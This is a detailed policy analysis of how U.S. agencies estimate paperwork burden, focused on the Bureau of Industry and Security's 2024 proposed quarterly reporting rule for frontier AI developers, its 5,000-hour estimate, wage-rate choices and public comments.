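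On a narrow reading, the burden consists of finding, writing up, reviewing and sending existing test results. A company that has run no tests can report that it has none. The agency does not need the usual-and-customary exclusion to leave out testing time, because that exclusion concerns work "necessary to comply", and a company can comply with a request for existing results without running a test.

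The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes a similar distinction for chemicals. Its page about collecting chemical information has separate entries for test data that EPA can order companies to produce and for unpublished health and safety studies. When EPA orders tests, it includes the testing in its burden estimate. In a supporting statement for chemical test rules, EPA (2020) assumed that companies would run mostly screening-level tests over the next three years and committed to revising its estimates if it required other kinds. Under *Test Results, Test Rules*, a request within the same clearance, companies must also provide a final report after each test, put it through corporate and laboratory review, and keep records.

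The broader reading is based on the definition of burden, which covers resources that people spend to "generate" information as well as to provide it. The history of the 1995 Act gives this reading some support. OMB's proposed regulation of June 1995 quotes Senator Sam Nunn, who managed the bill in the Senate, as saying that the new definition would capture "the full range of regulatory paperwork compliance costs". The final regulation's preamble cites committee reports that counted the cost of technology to "gather, obtain, compile, or report" information.

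A practical argument also supports the broader reading. A developer that has to tell a national security agency every quarter that it has not tested for biological risks may well start testing. The rule would then have caused testing that it did not require, and an estimate that covers only the write-up would leave out most of the burden the rule created.

The narrow reading fits the legal text better. "Generate" clearly covers a test a company must run to answer, but applying it to a test the company could lawfully skip is a stretch. Nunn was also talking about the costs of compliance, which do not include voluntary tests. The practical argument gives an agency good reason to discuss induced testing when it weighs the rule's overall costs, but it does not make that testing a burden under the PRA.

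Leaving testing hours out of the estimate assumes that a company with no test results can answer "none." If the agency treated a report without results as incomplete, or asked follow-up questions that a company could answer only by running a test, the testing would count toward the burden, except where the agency showed that it was customary. The executive order leaves some room for requiring tests, because its wording can be read as assuming that every covered model will have undergone relevant testing. The agency could remove most of the doubt by stating in the rule that no company has to run a new test.

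Even under the narrow reading, the estimated hours can be high. Developers write test results for their own engineers, so the estimate includes the time needed to explain them to outsiders, check them for trade secrets and get lawyers to approve the wording.

### What the hours leave out

Burden estimates tend to omit some costs that fit the definition of burden. In a memorandum to agencies, *Improving Access to Public Benefits Programs Through the Paperwork Reduction Act*, Young and Mancini (2022) called for more complete accounts of the burden on people who apply for public benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum covers learning costs, such as the time needed to understand who is eligible, and psychological costs, such as stress that delays someone from finishing a form.

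Businesses also spend time learning whether a rule applies to them. A company close to a reporting threshold may take several days to establish that it does not have to report. The formula excludes this time unless the agency counts the company as a respondent.

The definition excludes other costs that result from reporting but are not resources spent on it. If a developer's lawyers need ten hours to check a report, and the company holds back a new model for a week until they finish, the estimate includes the ten hours but not the lost week of sales. The lost sales do not fit under question 13 either, because they are not spending.

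Burden estimates include the hours that staff spend encrypting a report or removing secrets from it, but not the expected loss from a leak. A report on a developer's security measures and its model's most dangerous abilities would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. BIS proposed to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which restricts publication but cannot rule out theft.

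Burden estimates include some of the time that managers spend on a reporting rule. OIRA's guide lists executives among the four categories of labour that agencies should consider, so an estimate should include the time a chief executive spends reviewing the report. It probably should not include a board meeting about whether to keep the next model below the reporting threshold, because the company could complete the report without that meeting.

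## How hours become dollars

In question 12 of the supporting statement, the agency multiplies the burden hours by an hourly rate to estimate the cost of respondents' time. The total cost to respondents is that amount plus the cost of purchases in question 13, but agencies often publish only the purchase figure, which is often zero.

Staff time usually costs far more than purchases. The Congressional Research Service (2009) valued the 9.9 billion hours of federal paperwork at the time at an assumed $40 an hour, including benefits and overhead. The hours came to nearly $400 billion and other financial costs to about $60 billion, so time made up more than 85 percent of the total.

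### Why purchases often come out at zero

OMB's instructions, as given in the NRC's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, split question 13 into two components. The first is capital and start-up costs, which include computers, software, testing equipment and record storage. The agency spreads these costs over the equipment's expected useful life. The second is running costs and purchased services.

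If ten AI developers each buy a $90,000 logging system that will last five years and pay $6,000 a year for support, the answer to question 13 is 10 × ($90,000 ÷ 5 + $6,000) = $240,000 a year. This figure leaves out the discount rate, which OMB also asks for.

The instructions also generally exclude purchases a company makes as part of its customary business, to comply with some other requirement, or for any reason other than to give the government information or keep records for it. A company that fills in a spreadsheet on computers it already owns has bought nothing, so the correct estimate for purchases can be zero.

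In *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, the 2025 supporting statement for its industrial surveys, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes an Excel form and expects nearly all companies to have the information on computer. BIS answered question 13 with "Not applicable." OMB asks for a brief explanation when an item does not apply, and BIS gave none. Taken literally, the answer means that none of 28,000 companies will pay an outside lawyer or accountant to review a mandatory survey about its finances and supply chain. That is hard to believe, although most may spend little.

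Federal Register notices often have a line for the total annual cost to the public, and it too is sometimes zero. OMB's form instructions, in a copy from HHS, exclude the value of respondents' hours from the cost figure that an agency gives OIRA. An agency that copies this figure into a notice will therefore print a zero whenever respondents have nothing to buy, however long the form takes.

For years, BIS has listed burden hours alongside a cost of $0. In 2002 the Department of Commerce (2002) expected the same industrial surveys to take 6,000 respondents four hours each, or 24,000 hours, at a cost of $0. For a separate set of surveys, on whether imports threaten national security, BIS listed 12,000 hours and a cost of $0. In a June 2025 notice, it listed 308,000 hours for the industrial surveys and a cost to the public of $0. BIS asked for comments on the accuracy of the "time and cost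 burden", but the notice did not mention that it had a dollar estimate.

According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO found that OIRA had sometimes approved collections whose agencies did not estimate the cost of the burden hours.

### A federal salary as the price

BIS did price the hours in its 2025 supporting statement. It planned to send out 28,000 surveys a year and assumed that 75 percent of the companies would respond, which gives 21,000 responses. At 11 hours each, they would take 231,000 hours. BIS multiplied those hours by $57.78, the hourly pay of a federal employee at GS-13 Step 1, the lowest step of the thirteenth of 15 grades on the government's main pay scale:

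231,000 × $57.78 = $13,347,180

The 308,000 hours in the same answer are based on the different assumption that every company responds (28,000 × 11 = 308,000). At $57.78 an hour, that many hours would cost $17,796,240, about $4.4 million more than BIS reported. If the 75 percent figure is right, the dollar figure is consistent with it and BIS has overstated the hours by a third.

BIS did not explain the mismatch. The surveys are mandatory, so a 75 percent response rate implies that a quarter of the companies either ignore a legal duty or do not owe a response, perhaps because they have closed. Some of them will still spend time reading the survey. BIS received one public comment on the renewal during the 60-day period and described it as non-responsive, so apparently nobody challenged the arithmetic.

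BIS expected individual surveys to take between 8 and 14 hours, with an average of 11. For 21,000 responses, that range puts the cost between $9.7 million and $17.0 million.

In its 2025 method, BIS chose the GS-13 rate on the assumption that an hour of staff time costs a company about as much as an hour of the federal employee who works on the assessment. The statement contains no evidence for this. A federal salary is easy to look up and doesn't require knowing who fills in the form, but it gives the same hourly cost for every industry, including AI developers and vaccine manufacturers. BIS listed five surveys it had run since the previous approval, on subjects including drug ingredients, flu vaccines, older types of computer chip and "Frontier Artificial Intelligence." The AI survey is probably the one from January 2024, which would mean BIS ran it under this generic clearance.

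The rate also leaves out benefits and overhead. BIS used the same $57.78 to estimate the government's cost in question 14, but added 20 percent for overhead. Adding 20 percent to the companies' rate would have raised it to $69.34 and their total to about $16.0 million.

### The $44 rate of 2026

In February 2026, eight months after the notice that listed a cost of zero, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a notice about orders under the Defense Production Act, such as directives on which contracts a company must fill first. BIS expected 500 respondents to spend 18 hours each, or 9,000 hours in total, and listed a cost to the public of $396,000.

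Dividing $396,000 by 9,000 hours gives exactly $44 an hour. The round result suggests that this time BIS estimated the cost of the hours rather than reporting purchases, although the notice gives neither a wage nor a method. At the GS-13 rate from 2025, the same hours would have cost $520,020.

A rate of $44 an hour is low for almost any professional work. Private employers paid an average of $46.89 an hour in wages and benefits in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). That average includes shop assistants and cleaners as well as engineers.

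The two notices also show that the cost line doesn't mean the same thing in every BIS notice. One reports a cost to the public of $396,000 for 9,000 hours of paperwork, while the other reports no cost for 308,000 hours.

### Wages by occupation

In its instructions, OMB asks for "appropriate wage rate categories", which suggests pricing each kind of worker's time separately. The usual source for wages is the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which surveys employers about pay in about 830 occupations. The table uses median hourly wages for May 2025 from BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) and shows how two common additions change them.

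| Occupation | Median wage | With benefits | Wage doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | $67.45 | $96 | $134.90 |
| Lawyers | $76.76 | $110 | $153.52 |
| Compliance officers | $38.81 | $55 | $77.62 |

The benefits column uses the private-industry average, in which wages make up $32.82 of the $46.89 hourly cost of labor. Benefits are 30 percent of that total but 43 percent of the wage, so an agency that starts from a wage has to multiply it by about 1.43. Multiplying by 1.30 is an easy mistake, and it would put the research scientist's hourly cost at $88 instead of $96.

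Some agencies add overhead as well. *Attachment F. Industry Wage Rates (2022$)*, a wage table for manufacturing, starts with a professional's wage of $46.01, adds $23.27 in benefits, and adds 20 percent of the sum for overhead. The loaded wage is $83.14, 1.8 times the original.

The Department of Health and Human Services has a simpler rule. Its analysts may double the pre-tax wage when they have no better data for the industry or programme, according to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026). The doubling covers benefits, taxes and indirect costs such as rent, utilities and administrative oversight. In Kearsley's example, a lawyer's median wage of $74.58 becomes $149.16. The guidance is for analysing the costs and benefits of regulations, but an agency can use the same method in a supporting statement.

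How much overhead to include in the hourly cost is debatable. A company's rent does not go up because an engineer spends ten hours on a report, but if reporting takes enough time that the company has to hire someone, the new employee needs a desk, a laptop and a manager. Doubling the wage is therefore easier to defend for a large, permanent reporting duty than for a single survey.

The choice of occupation affects the estimate about as much as the choice of multiplier. The GS-13 rate of $57.78 is close to the hourly cost of a compliance officer with benefits, so it may be a reasonable rate for a survey mostly about sales, staff and suppliers. It is well below the cost of a research scientist or a lawyer. If a scientist spends half the hours on a report, and a lawyer and a compliance officer each spend a quarter, the doubled wages average $125 an hour.

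An agency also has to choose between the median and the mean wage. A few very high earners raise the mean but hardly move the median, and the total cost of many people's time depends on the mean. Lawyers' mean wage is $89.35 an hour, 16 percent above their median. For research scientists, the gap is about 10 percent.

### What AI laboratories pay

National wage data probably greatly understate pay at the leading AI developers. The category of computer and information research scientists covers 37,200 people nationwide, only some of whom work at AI companies. The highest-paid tenth earned at least $111.60 an hour in 2024, according to *National Wages 15-1221.00* on O*NET OnLine, a careers website that uses BLS data. The median would be the same even if everyone in that tenth earned $1,000 an hour.

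The BLS definition of wages is also narrow. It includes base pay, commissions and production bonuses, but excludes other bonuses and employers' spending on supplementary benefits. Its list of included pay does not mention company stock, which can be the largest part of a researcher's compensation.

For example, Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month, according to filings for its planned stock market listing reported in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Over a standard work year of 2,080 hours, that is about $617 an hour, more than nine times the median wage of a research scientist and more than four times the doubled wage.

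OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and spent about £87.3 million on wages and £168 million on stock awards, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's accounts. Wages alone averaged about £794,000 per employee.

These averages need adjusting before they can be used to estimate the cost of a government report. A compliance officer who assembles the filing probably earns much less than the researchers who supply the facts, and a stock award can be worth far more on paper than the company meant to pay for a year's work. A cloud provider that had to report a computing cluster might also pay salaries closer to normal.

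The usual argument for valuing time at what the employer pays for it still applies. An employer that spends $617 on an hour of work presumably expects at least that much value from it, and loses roughly that much when the hour goes to paperwork. Even a doubled BLS median is probably too low for the hours researchers spend on a report.

### Pricing 5,000 hours

BIS gave no dollar figure for the 5,000 hours in its 2024 proposal. It said in the Federal Register only that the extra hours did not require a change to the cost estimate for the generic clearance. The table shows what the 5,000 hours would cost at six hourly rates.

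| Basis for the rate | Rate per hour | Cost of 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| BIS notice, February 2026 | $44 | $220,000 |
| GS-13 Step 1, BIS supporting statement, 2025 | $57.78 | $288,900 |
| Research scientist, median wage with benefits | $96 | $480,000 |
| Research scientist, median wage doubled | $134.90 | $674,500 |
| Anthropic's average compensation, 2026 | $617 | $3,085,000 |
| Outside counsel (assumed rate) | $1,000 | $5,000,000 |

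The rate for outside counsel is an illustrative round number, since fees vary widely with the law firm and the lawyer's seniority. The other five rates come from published figures, and the highest is 14 times the lowest. An agency could defend either of the two BIS rates or the doubled wage with an official document, but the highest of these three rates triples the cost compared with the lowest for the same hours.

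None of these totals would strain a leading developer. Kabir puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, so $5 million would be about 0.015 percent of it. The cost matters more when an agency compares the reports with a cheaper way of getting the same information, or when a much smaller company crosses the reporting threshold.

No company would hand all of its reporting to a law firm, so the bottom row is an extreme case. A more realistic split might be 4,500 hours of staff time at $134.90 an hour and 500 hours of outside counsel at $1,000 an hour. That would cost $607,050 for staff and $500,000 for outside counsel, who would account for 10 percent of the hours but 45 percent of the $1,107,050 total.

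Because the lawyers' fees count as a purchase, the published burden would fall to 4,500 hours, and a notice in the June 2025 style would list a cost to the public of $500,000. If BIS answered question 13 with "Not applicable", as it did for the industrial surveys, both the hours and the dollars would omit the lawyers' work.

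## The 2024 proposed rule and its 5,000 hours

BIS proposed its AI reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. The rule would have added one section, 702.7, to the regulations under which BIS already surveys American industry. BIS had asked similar questions in its January 2024 survey, which it described as a pilot in the press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). That survey was a single request, whereas the rule would have required companies to report every quarter for as long as they stayed above the reporting thresholds.

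### Who would have had to report

A company would have had to report if it trained a large enough AI model, acquired or built a large enough computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months.

For models, the threshold was a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. BIS followed the industry convention of counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. In 2024, it believed that all or virtually all models in use fell below this threshold.

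A cluster met the threshold if it could, in theory, perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training and its machines were connected by data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. The connections could be indirect, so if machine A connected to B and B connected to C, all three belonged to the same cluster. BIS did not count speed gained through sparsity, a technique that raises the rated speed of some chips by skipping zeros in the calculation.

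About 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would reach the cluster threshold. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the training threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower, but at 40 percent of full speed the cluster would still need only 29 days.

The 5,000 hours exclude models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because BIS left them out of the proposed rule and planned to cover them in a separate survey. Executive Order 14110 had set a much lower threshold for these models, 10^23 operations.

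### From the first notice to the last affirmation

A covered company would first have emailed BIS a notice of the above-threshold activities it planned for the next six months. Notices would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Because each notice covered six months and notices were due every three months, a planned training run would usually have appeared in two notices before it began.

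After receiving a notice, BIS would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 calendar days. If BIS considered a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to resubmit it, and BIS could have kept returning it until it was complete. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company would have had 7 days to reply but could have asked for more time. BIS set no deadlines for its own steps.

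One round could take most of a quarter. Suppose a company gives notice on 15 April, receives questions the same day and answers on 15 May. BIS takes two weeks to find a gap, the company uses its 14 days to fill it, and BIS takes another two weeks to ask for a clarification. The company's last reply is due on 3 July, 12 days before its next notice.

A company that stopped all such activity would still have had to email BIS every quarter to affirm that it had nothing to report, until it had sent seven consecutive affirmations. If it gave its only notice on 15 April 2025, its last affirmation would have been due on 15 January 2027.

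In the preamble, BIS described two concessions that would have saved companies a lot of time. Companies that had already answered the January survey in full would report only additions and changes, and any company with nothing new since its last report could send a simple notification. Neither concession appears in the regulatory text, under which BIS sends questions after every notice of activity. A company that spent nine months training one model might therefore have sent short quarterly updates or answered a full questionnaire several times.

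### What BIS would have asked

The regulatory text listed four topics that the questions had to cover:

- current or planned work on training, developing or producing models, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect the training process
- who owns and holds the model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), and how the company protects them
- the results of relevant red-team tests, with a description of what the company had done to meet its safety objectives
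- other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities and risks that concern national security

BIS could add to this list, because under the proposed rule the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. The agency planned to send the form and its instructions only after a company had given notice, so commenters had to judge the hours estimate without seeing the questionnaire. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* referred companies to the list of topics if they wanted to start preparing answers early.

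The topics mostly concern "dual-use foundation models," the executive order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. A cloud provider that owned a large cluster but trained no such models would have had little to report on most of them. The executive order required cluster owners to report the existence, location and computing power of each cluster. That might take a few hours, while a developer could need weeks to describe its security measures and test results.

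Opinions about the workload depend on which part of the process people have in mind. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, wrote that the rule required little more than an email or two every few months. This fairly describes the notices and affirmations, but most of the hours would have gone into answering BIS's questions. Bullock described BIS's power to ask them as extremely broad.

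### The estimate and what it leaves out

BIS wrote that the survey would have "an estimated burden of 5,000 hours per year aggregated across all new respondents." It did not break the total down by task, say how many respondents or responses the total covered, or give a dollar figure for the time. It also did not explain how it calculated the total or whether it included start-up work.

The January survey would have been an obvious source. BIS had just asked some of the same companies similar questions and could have asked how long they had spent answering. The proposal does not mention BIS doing so.

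The only count of companies appears elsewhere in the preamble, where BIS explains why the rule would not harm small businesses. BIS assessed that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. Dividing the 5,000 hours by possible numbers of respondents gives the following averages.

| Companies reporting | Hours per company per year | Hours per company per quarter |
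|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | 83 |
| 10 | 500 | 125 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 |

Split among 15 companies, 5,000 hours would give each about two weeks of one employee's time per quarter for the notice, the answers, any corrections and legal review, while five companies would each have more than six weeks. The objection that 5,000 hours is too low is therefore much stronger if BIS was thinking of 15 companies than if it was thinking of five.

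It is hard to tell how many companies BIS assumed, if it assumed a number at all. The number can't have been zero, because a rule with no respondents has no burden. The total does not divide evenly among fifteen companies, but it comes to exactly 125 hours per company per quarter for ten companies and 250 for five. This is only weak evidence against fifteen, since BIS may have rounded the total.

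BIS may also have assumed more than 15 respondents. Its range covered companies that already exceeded the thresholds, but the rule applied as well to companies that planned to exceed them within six months, and BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow. With 25 respondents, the average would fall to 200 hours per company a year, or 50 per quarter.

The quarterly averages also don't show the difference between a company's first report and its later ones. If the first set of answers took 200 hours and each of the next three updates took 44, the company would spend 332 hours in the year, almost exactly the average for 15 companies, but its staff would have to work 200 of those hours within about a month.

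### Which respondents are "new"?

The phrase "all new respondents" makes the arithmetic even less certain. It could mean everyone who would report under the new rule. In that case, the 5,000 hours cover the whole burden, and the table above is correct for each number of companies.

It could instead mean only companies that had not answered the January survey. The preamble offers some support for this reading, because it distinguishes companies that completed the survey from "any other companies" and says the first group's reporting would be lighter. The estimate would then leave out the earlier respondents, even though they would also have owed quarterly reports. Those respondents probably included the largest developers, which were likely to have the most to report.

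Suppose the rule covered 15 companies, ten of which had already answered the survey. If "new" means every company under the rule, the 5,000 hours average 333 per company each year. If "new" excludes the ten earlier respondents, the estimate includes an average of 1,000 hours a year for each of the other five and none for the ten.

The broader meaning seems more likely, because BIS attributed the 5,000 hours to the survey "required by this proposed rule" and called them an increase in burden, and the earlier respondents' quarterly reports would also have been an increase. BIS did not print the number of respondents next to the hours, so the meaning remains uncertain.

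### The clearance BIS planned to use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended to collect the AI reports under its existing generic clearance for industrial surveys, OMB control number 0694-0119, rather than seek a separate approval. BIS's 2022 supporting statement, in force when it proposed the rule, has the same figures as the 2025 statement: 28,000 companies, 8 to 14 hours each and 308,000 hours in total.

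The 5,000 hours equal 1.6 percent of that total. BIS wrote that the addition did not require changing the clearance's burden or cost estimates.

This makes sense if the 308,000 hours are a ceiling rather than a forecast. BIS estimated 24,000 hours for the clearance in 2002, but the total had reached 308,000 by March 2016, according to the Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2016). BIS used the same number in 2019, 2022 and 2025. A forecast of how many companies BIS would survey would probably have changed at least slightly in those nine years.

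The Bureau of Industry and Security also treats the total like a budget. In its statement for the microelectronics survey, it described the full 308,000 hours as an "unused balance", calculated that 292,000 hours and 27,000 responses would remain after the survey, and requested no increase.

The balance was probably large enough for the AI reports. BIS listed five surveys it ran between the 2022 and 2025 renewals. Even if the 28,000 responses had to cover all three years, the surveys would have had to average 5,600 companies each to use them up, and the microelectronics survey was meant for about 1,000.

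In a budget this large, a small, demanding collection barely changes the average. Fifteen companies reporting quarterly would submit 60 responses a year, so 5,000 hours would come to about 83 hours per response. If BIS had added those responses and hours to the clearance's totals, the average time per response would have risen only from 11 hours to about 11.2.

### Whether the AI reports fit the clearance

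Whether BIS could use the clearance for this purpose depends on more than the size of the balance. Cass Sunstein, then head of OIRA, explained when agencies may use generic clearances in a 2010 memorandum, *Paperwork Reduction Act*. The collections must use "very similar methods", and OMB must be able to judge in advance why the agency needs the information and how useful it will be.

Sunstein added that most generic clearances cover voluntary, low-burden and uncontroversial collections. *Flexibilities under the Paperwork Reduction Act for Compliance with Information Collection Requirements* (Shelanski 2016), a later OIRA memorandum, repeated this description. The word "most" makes these features typical rather than compulsory.

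BIS had a reasonable case for covering the AI reports under this clearance. OMB had repeatedly approved it for mandatory surveys, so being mandatory could not disqualify the AI reports. They would have relied on the same section of the Defense Production Act as the other surveys and had the same confidentiality protection. BIS had more than 25 years of experience with industrial surveys, and according to Bullock it had already assessed the AI industry once, in 1994.

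BIS could also argue that the burden was low. Sunstein allowed agencies to consider the total burden, the number of respondents or the burden per respondent. By federal standards, 5,000 hours and 15 companies are both small, though the burden per respondent is high.

Speed was the main reason BIS gave for having a generic clearance. It explained in 2022 that obtaining a separate authorisation for each survey could take considerable time, even though the surveys often differed only in the industry they covered. For AI, BIS would also have wanted to change its questions as the models changed. Under a generic clearance, OMB reviews each new questionnaire, usually briefly, and the agency does not have to seek public comment again.

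But the AI reports differed from BIS's usual surveys in ways that affect the hours. They would have continued indefinitely, while the microelectronics survey was a one-time request and, Bullock notes, earlier surveys under the Act had mostly been one-off assessments of an industry. An average of 83 hours per report is also about six times the top of the 8-to-14-hour range. The average would have fallen to 14 hours only if about 89 companies had reported each quarter, six times the most BIS thought were above the thresholds.

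The type of question was different too. In 2022, BIS described a spreadsheet with drop-down menus and tick boxes. It kept open-ended questions to a minimum because they typically took respondents the most time. A company would probably have to write long open-ended answers to describe its defences against model theft or the results of a red-team test.

The AI rule's deadlines of 14 days for corrections and 7 for clarifications may also conflict with OMB's usual 30-day minimum for written responses. BIS had told OMB in 2022 that its surveys did not depart from the usual guidelines. BIS might have been able to justify the 7-day deadline, since the PRA regulation ordinarily excludes unscripted follow-up questions from its definition of "information". If that exclusion applied, the time companies spent answering those questions would not count towards the burden either.

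The most serious problem is that neither OMB, which must judge the need for the information in advance, nor the public could have considered whether quarterly reports from AI developers were necessary. BIS renewed the clearance in September 2022, 13 months before Executive Order 14110 called for reports on AI models. BIS received no comments on that renewal, which is unsurprising because the notice was about general industrial surveys.

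The public could comment on the AI rule itself, including its schedule and thresholds. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, argued that quarterly reporting was too frequent. But in the preamble, BIS neither stated that it had submitted the collection to OMB nor directed comments on the burden to OIRA. The regulation calls for both when a proposed rule contains a new collection. BIS apparently considered them unnecessary because it already had a clearance.

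The clearance had room for the 5,000 hours, but BIS had a weak case that it covered this kind of report. Speed is also a weaker reason to rely on the clearance for a regulation than for a single survey. BIS already had to publish the rule and take comments, and OMB could have reviewed the paperwork during the same months. The main extra work would have been a supporting statement, which would have had to show how BIS arrived at 5,000 hours.

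BIS could have kept most of the flexibility by requesting a separate generic clearance for AI reports, with its own limit on hours. OMB could also have intervened, but the rule never reached that stage. Under the 2010 memorandum, OMB returns a collection that does not fit its generic clearance or requires the agency to go through the full procedure, including public comment.

### What became of the rule

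President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to GAO. But BIS had also cited the Defense Production Act and the older Executive Order 13603 as authority for the rule. BIS could still try to require similar reports, although it would need a new justification for thresholds and questions that it had taken largely from the rescinded order.

BIS does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the proposal. In February 2026, *Docket No. 240905-0231*, a page on the Federal Register index FR Tracker, listed the September 2024 proposal as the docket's only document. This evidence is limited, because the docket number appears to contain the date 5 September 2024 and a later notice might have a different number. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry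 in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, also lists the rule as proposed but not finalised. The proposal has no legal force, so no company owes BIS a quarterly report under it.

The generic clearance outlasted the executive order, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied to renew it in 2025. In that request, BIS listed a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among its past surveys. This is probably the January 2024 pilot, but BIS gave no number of respondents or hours for it.

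The AI survey does not seem to have affected the 2025 estimate for the clearance. To support the 11-hour average, BIS named the same eight surveys as in 2022, in the same order, including ones on rocket propulsion and C-17 aircraft parts. BIS increased the length of experience it claimed from more than 25 years to more than 35, although only three years had passed.

A separate estimate for the AI survey may exist. BIS wrote one for the microelectronics survey, and the 2010 memorandum provides for OMB to post each collection made under a generic clearance in its public docket before the agency uses it. In the 2024 proposal, BIS directed readers to reginfo.gov for background materials on its earlier surveys. If BIS filed a supporting statement for the AI survey there, it should give the hours BIS expected one company's response to take, which would be the best available check on the 5,000-hour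 figure.

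## What the public comments disputed

Three trade associations told BIS that its estimate of 5,000 hours a year was too low, but none of them proposed another number. Each divided the total among 15 companies and objected to the result, about 333 hours per company per year. All three filed on 11 October 2024, the last day for comments.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which lobbies for American business in general, based its objection on "surveying our members". It did not say how many members it surveyed, what it asked them, or how many were large enough to have to report. The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) cited the experience of its nearly 400 member companies. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* uses the strongest wording, calling the figure a vast underestimate. It cites "industry experience" as the basis for this claim but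 does not specify which companies' experience it means.

The Chamber also misread the figure it was disputing, taking 333 hours as the most BIS expected any respondent to need. That figure is the lowest average BIS's range of companies allows, because it assumes 15 companies, the top of the range. CCIA treated the top of the range as BIS's estimate of the number of respondents.

The mistake weakens the objection. A member that needed 600 hours a year would exceed the average for 15 companies but not the 1,000-hour average for five. Its experience would therefore show that BIS's estimate was too low only if BIS had assumed about 15 companies. None of the three associations asked BIS how many respondents it had assumed or how it had divided the hours among tasks.

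### Why they expected the reports to take longer

The Chamber gave the most concrete reason, that a report would need staff from many teams. It listed the people who manage computing infrastructure, build models, run evaluations and red-team exercises, and forecast customers' demand for computing, as well as the lawyers who support them all. If a company split 83 hours per quarter equally among those five groups, each would get less than 17 hours, or about two working days, for its share of the notice, the answers and any corrections.

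A cloud provider has to predict customer demand before it can tell BIS which clusters it expects to build in the next six months, whereas a developer knows its own training plans.

All three associations also objected to quarterly reporting. This is mostly an objection to the rule rather than the estimate, because BIS gave its 5,000 hours as an annual total for a rule that already required quarterly reports. The estimate would be too low if BIS had calculated the hours for one survey like January's and forgotten to multiply by four. Nobody outside the agency could rule that out, because BIS did not show its arithmetic.

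CCIA said that quarterly reports would require BIS to review large amounts of information quickly, and SIIA warned that the volume could make the information less valuable. Both concerns are about practical utility, the test of whether an agency can use what it collects. They would matter even if the estimate of hours were perfect.

#### Clusters and models already reported

The associations had a better case when they complained that companies could not tell what they would have to file after their first report. For example, a company might finish a large cluster in March and run it unchanged for two years. The regulatory text in the Federal Register covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which does not include continuing to own one. On that reading, the company would report once and then send short affirmations. But the preamble describes quarterly notices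 from everyone "with models or clusters exceeding the technical thresholds", which suggests that the company would keep reporting for as long as it has the cluster.

If a full set of answers took 80 hours and an affirmation took one (both numbers are invented), the company would spend 83 hours in the first year under the first reading and 320 under the second. BIS and the associations could therefore have agreed on how long each task takes and still disagreed about the total by a factor of almost four.

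The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. A developer that keeps fine-tuning a model already in service could not easily tell whether each round was a separate training run or part of the original one. CCIA called this definition unclear and asked BIS to list activities that companies would not have to report.

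Mozilla (2024), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also found the word "planned" unclear. The proposal did not explain whether a start-up's early idea for a large model counted as a plan if it had no money to train the model. Mozilla expected this uncertainty to produce unnecessary notifications, including some from companies that wrongly believed the rule covered them. An estimate based on the number of companies above the thresholds would leave out the time those companies spent on paperwork.

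#### Counting computation

SIIA and CCIA pointed out that companies can calculate training computation in different ways. They wanted BIS to follow principles proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. BIS had settled part of the question with its rule for counting multiplications and additions.

Neither association connected this problem to the estimated hours, and it probably explains little of their disagreement with BIS. A developer planning a run of 10^27 operations is above the threshold on any sensible method. The choice of method matters to a company planning a run close to 10^26 operations, which may have to calculate carefully just to learn whether it must report.

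### The changes they asked for

The Chamber wanted annual reports, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted annual or semi-annual ones. Fewer reports would take fewer hours in total, though not proportionally fewer, because each would cover more.

The proposal required companies to describe their plans for the next six months, which suits a semi-annual schedule but not an annual one. Under an annual schedule, a company that filed in January would describe its plans up to July, and BIS would not learn about a training run planned for August until the following January, when the run could be over. The Chamber did not address this problem. BIS would have had to extend the planning period to a year, which would have required companies to make less certain forecasts.

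CCIA also asked for 60 days rather than 30 to answer BIS's questions. A longer deadline does not reduce the work, but it might let a company use its own staff instead of hiring outside lawyers. It would also fit awkwardly with quarterly notices. For the company in the earlier example, which gives notice on 15 April, another 30 days would move its last reply from 3 July to 2 August, more than two weeks after its next notice was due.

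Probably the most useful proposal came from CCIA, which asked BIS to let a company with nothing new since its first report affirm that its activities were continuing instead of answering in detail again. BIS only had to move its promise of a "simple notification" from the preamble into the regulatory text, and it would have lost no information.

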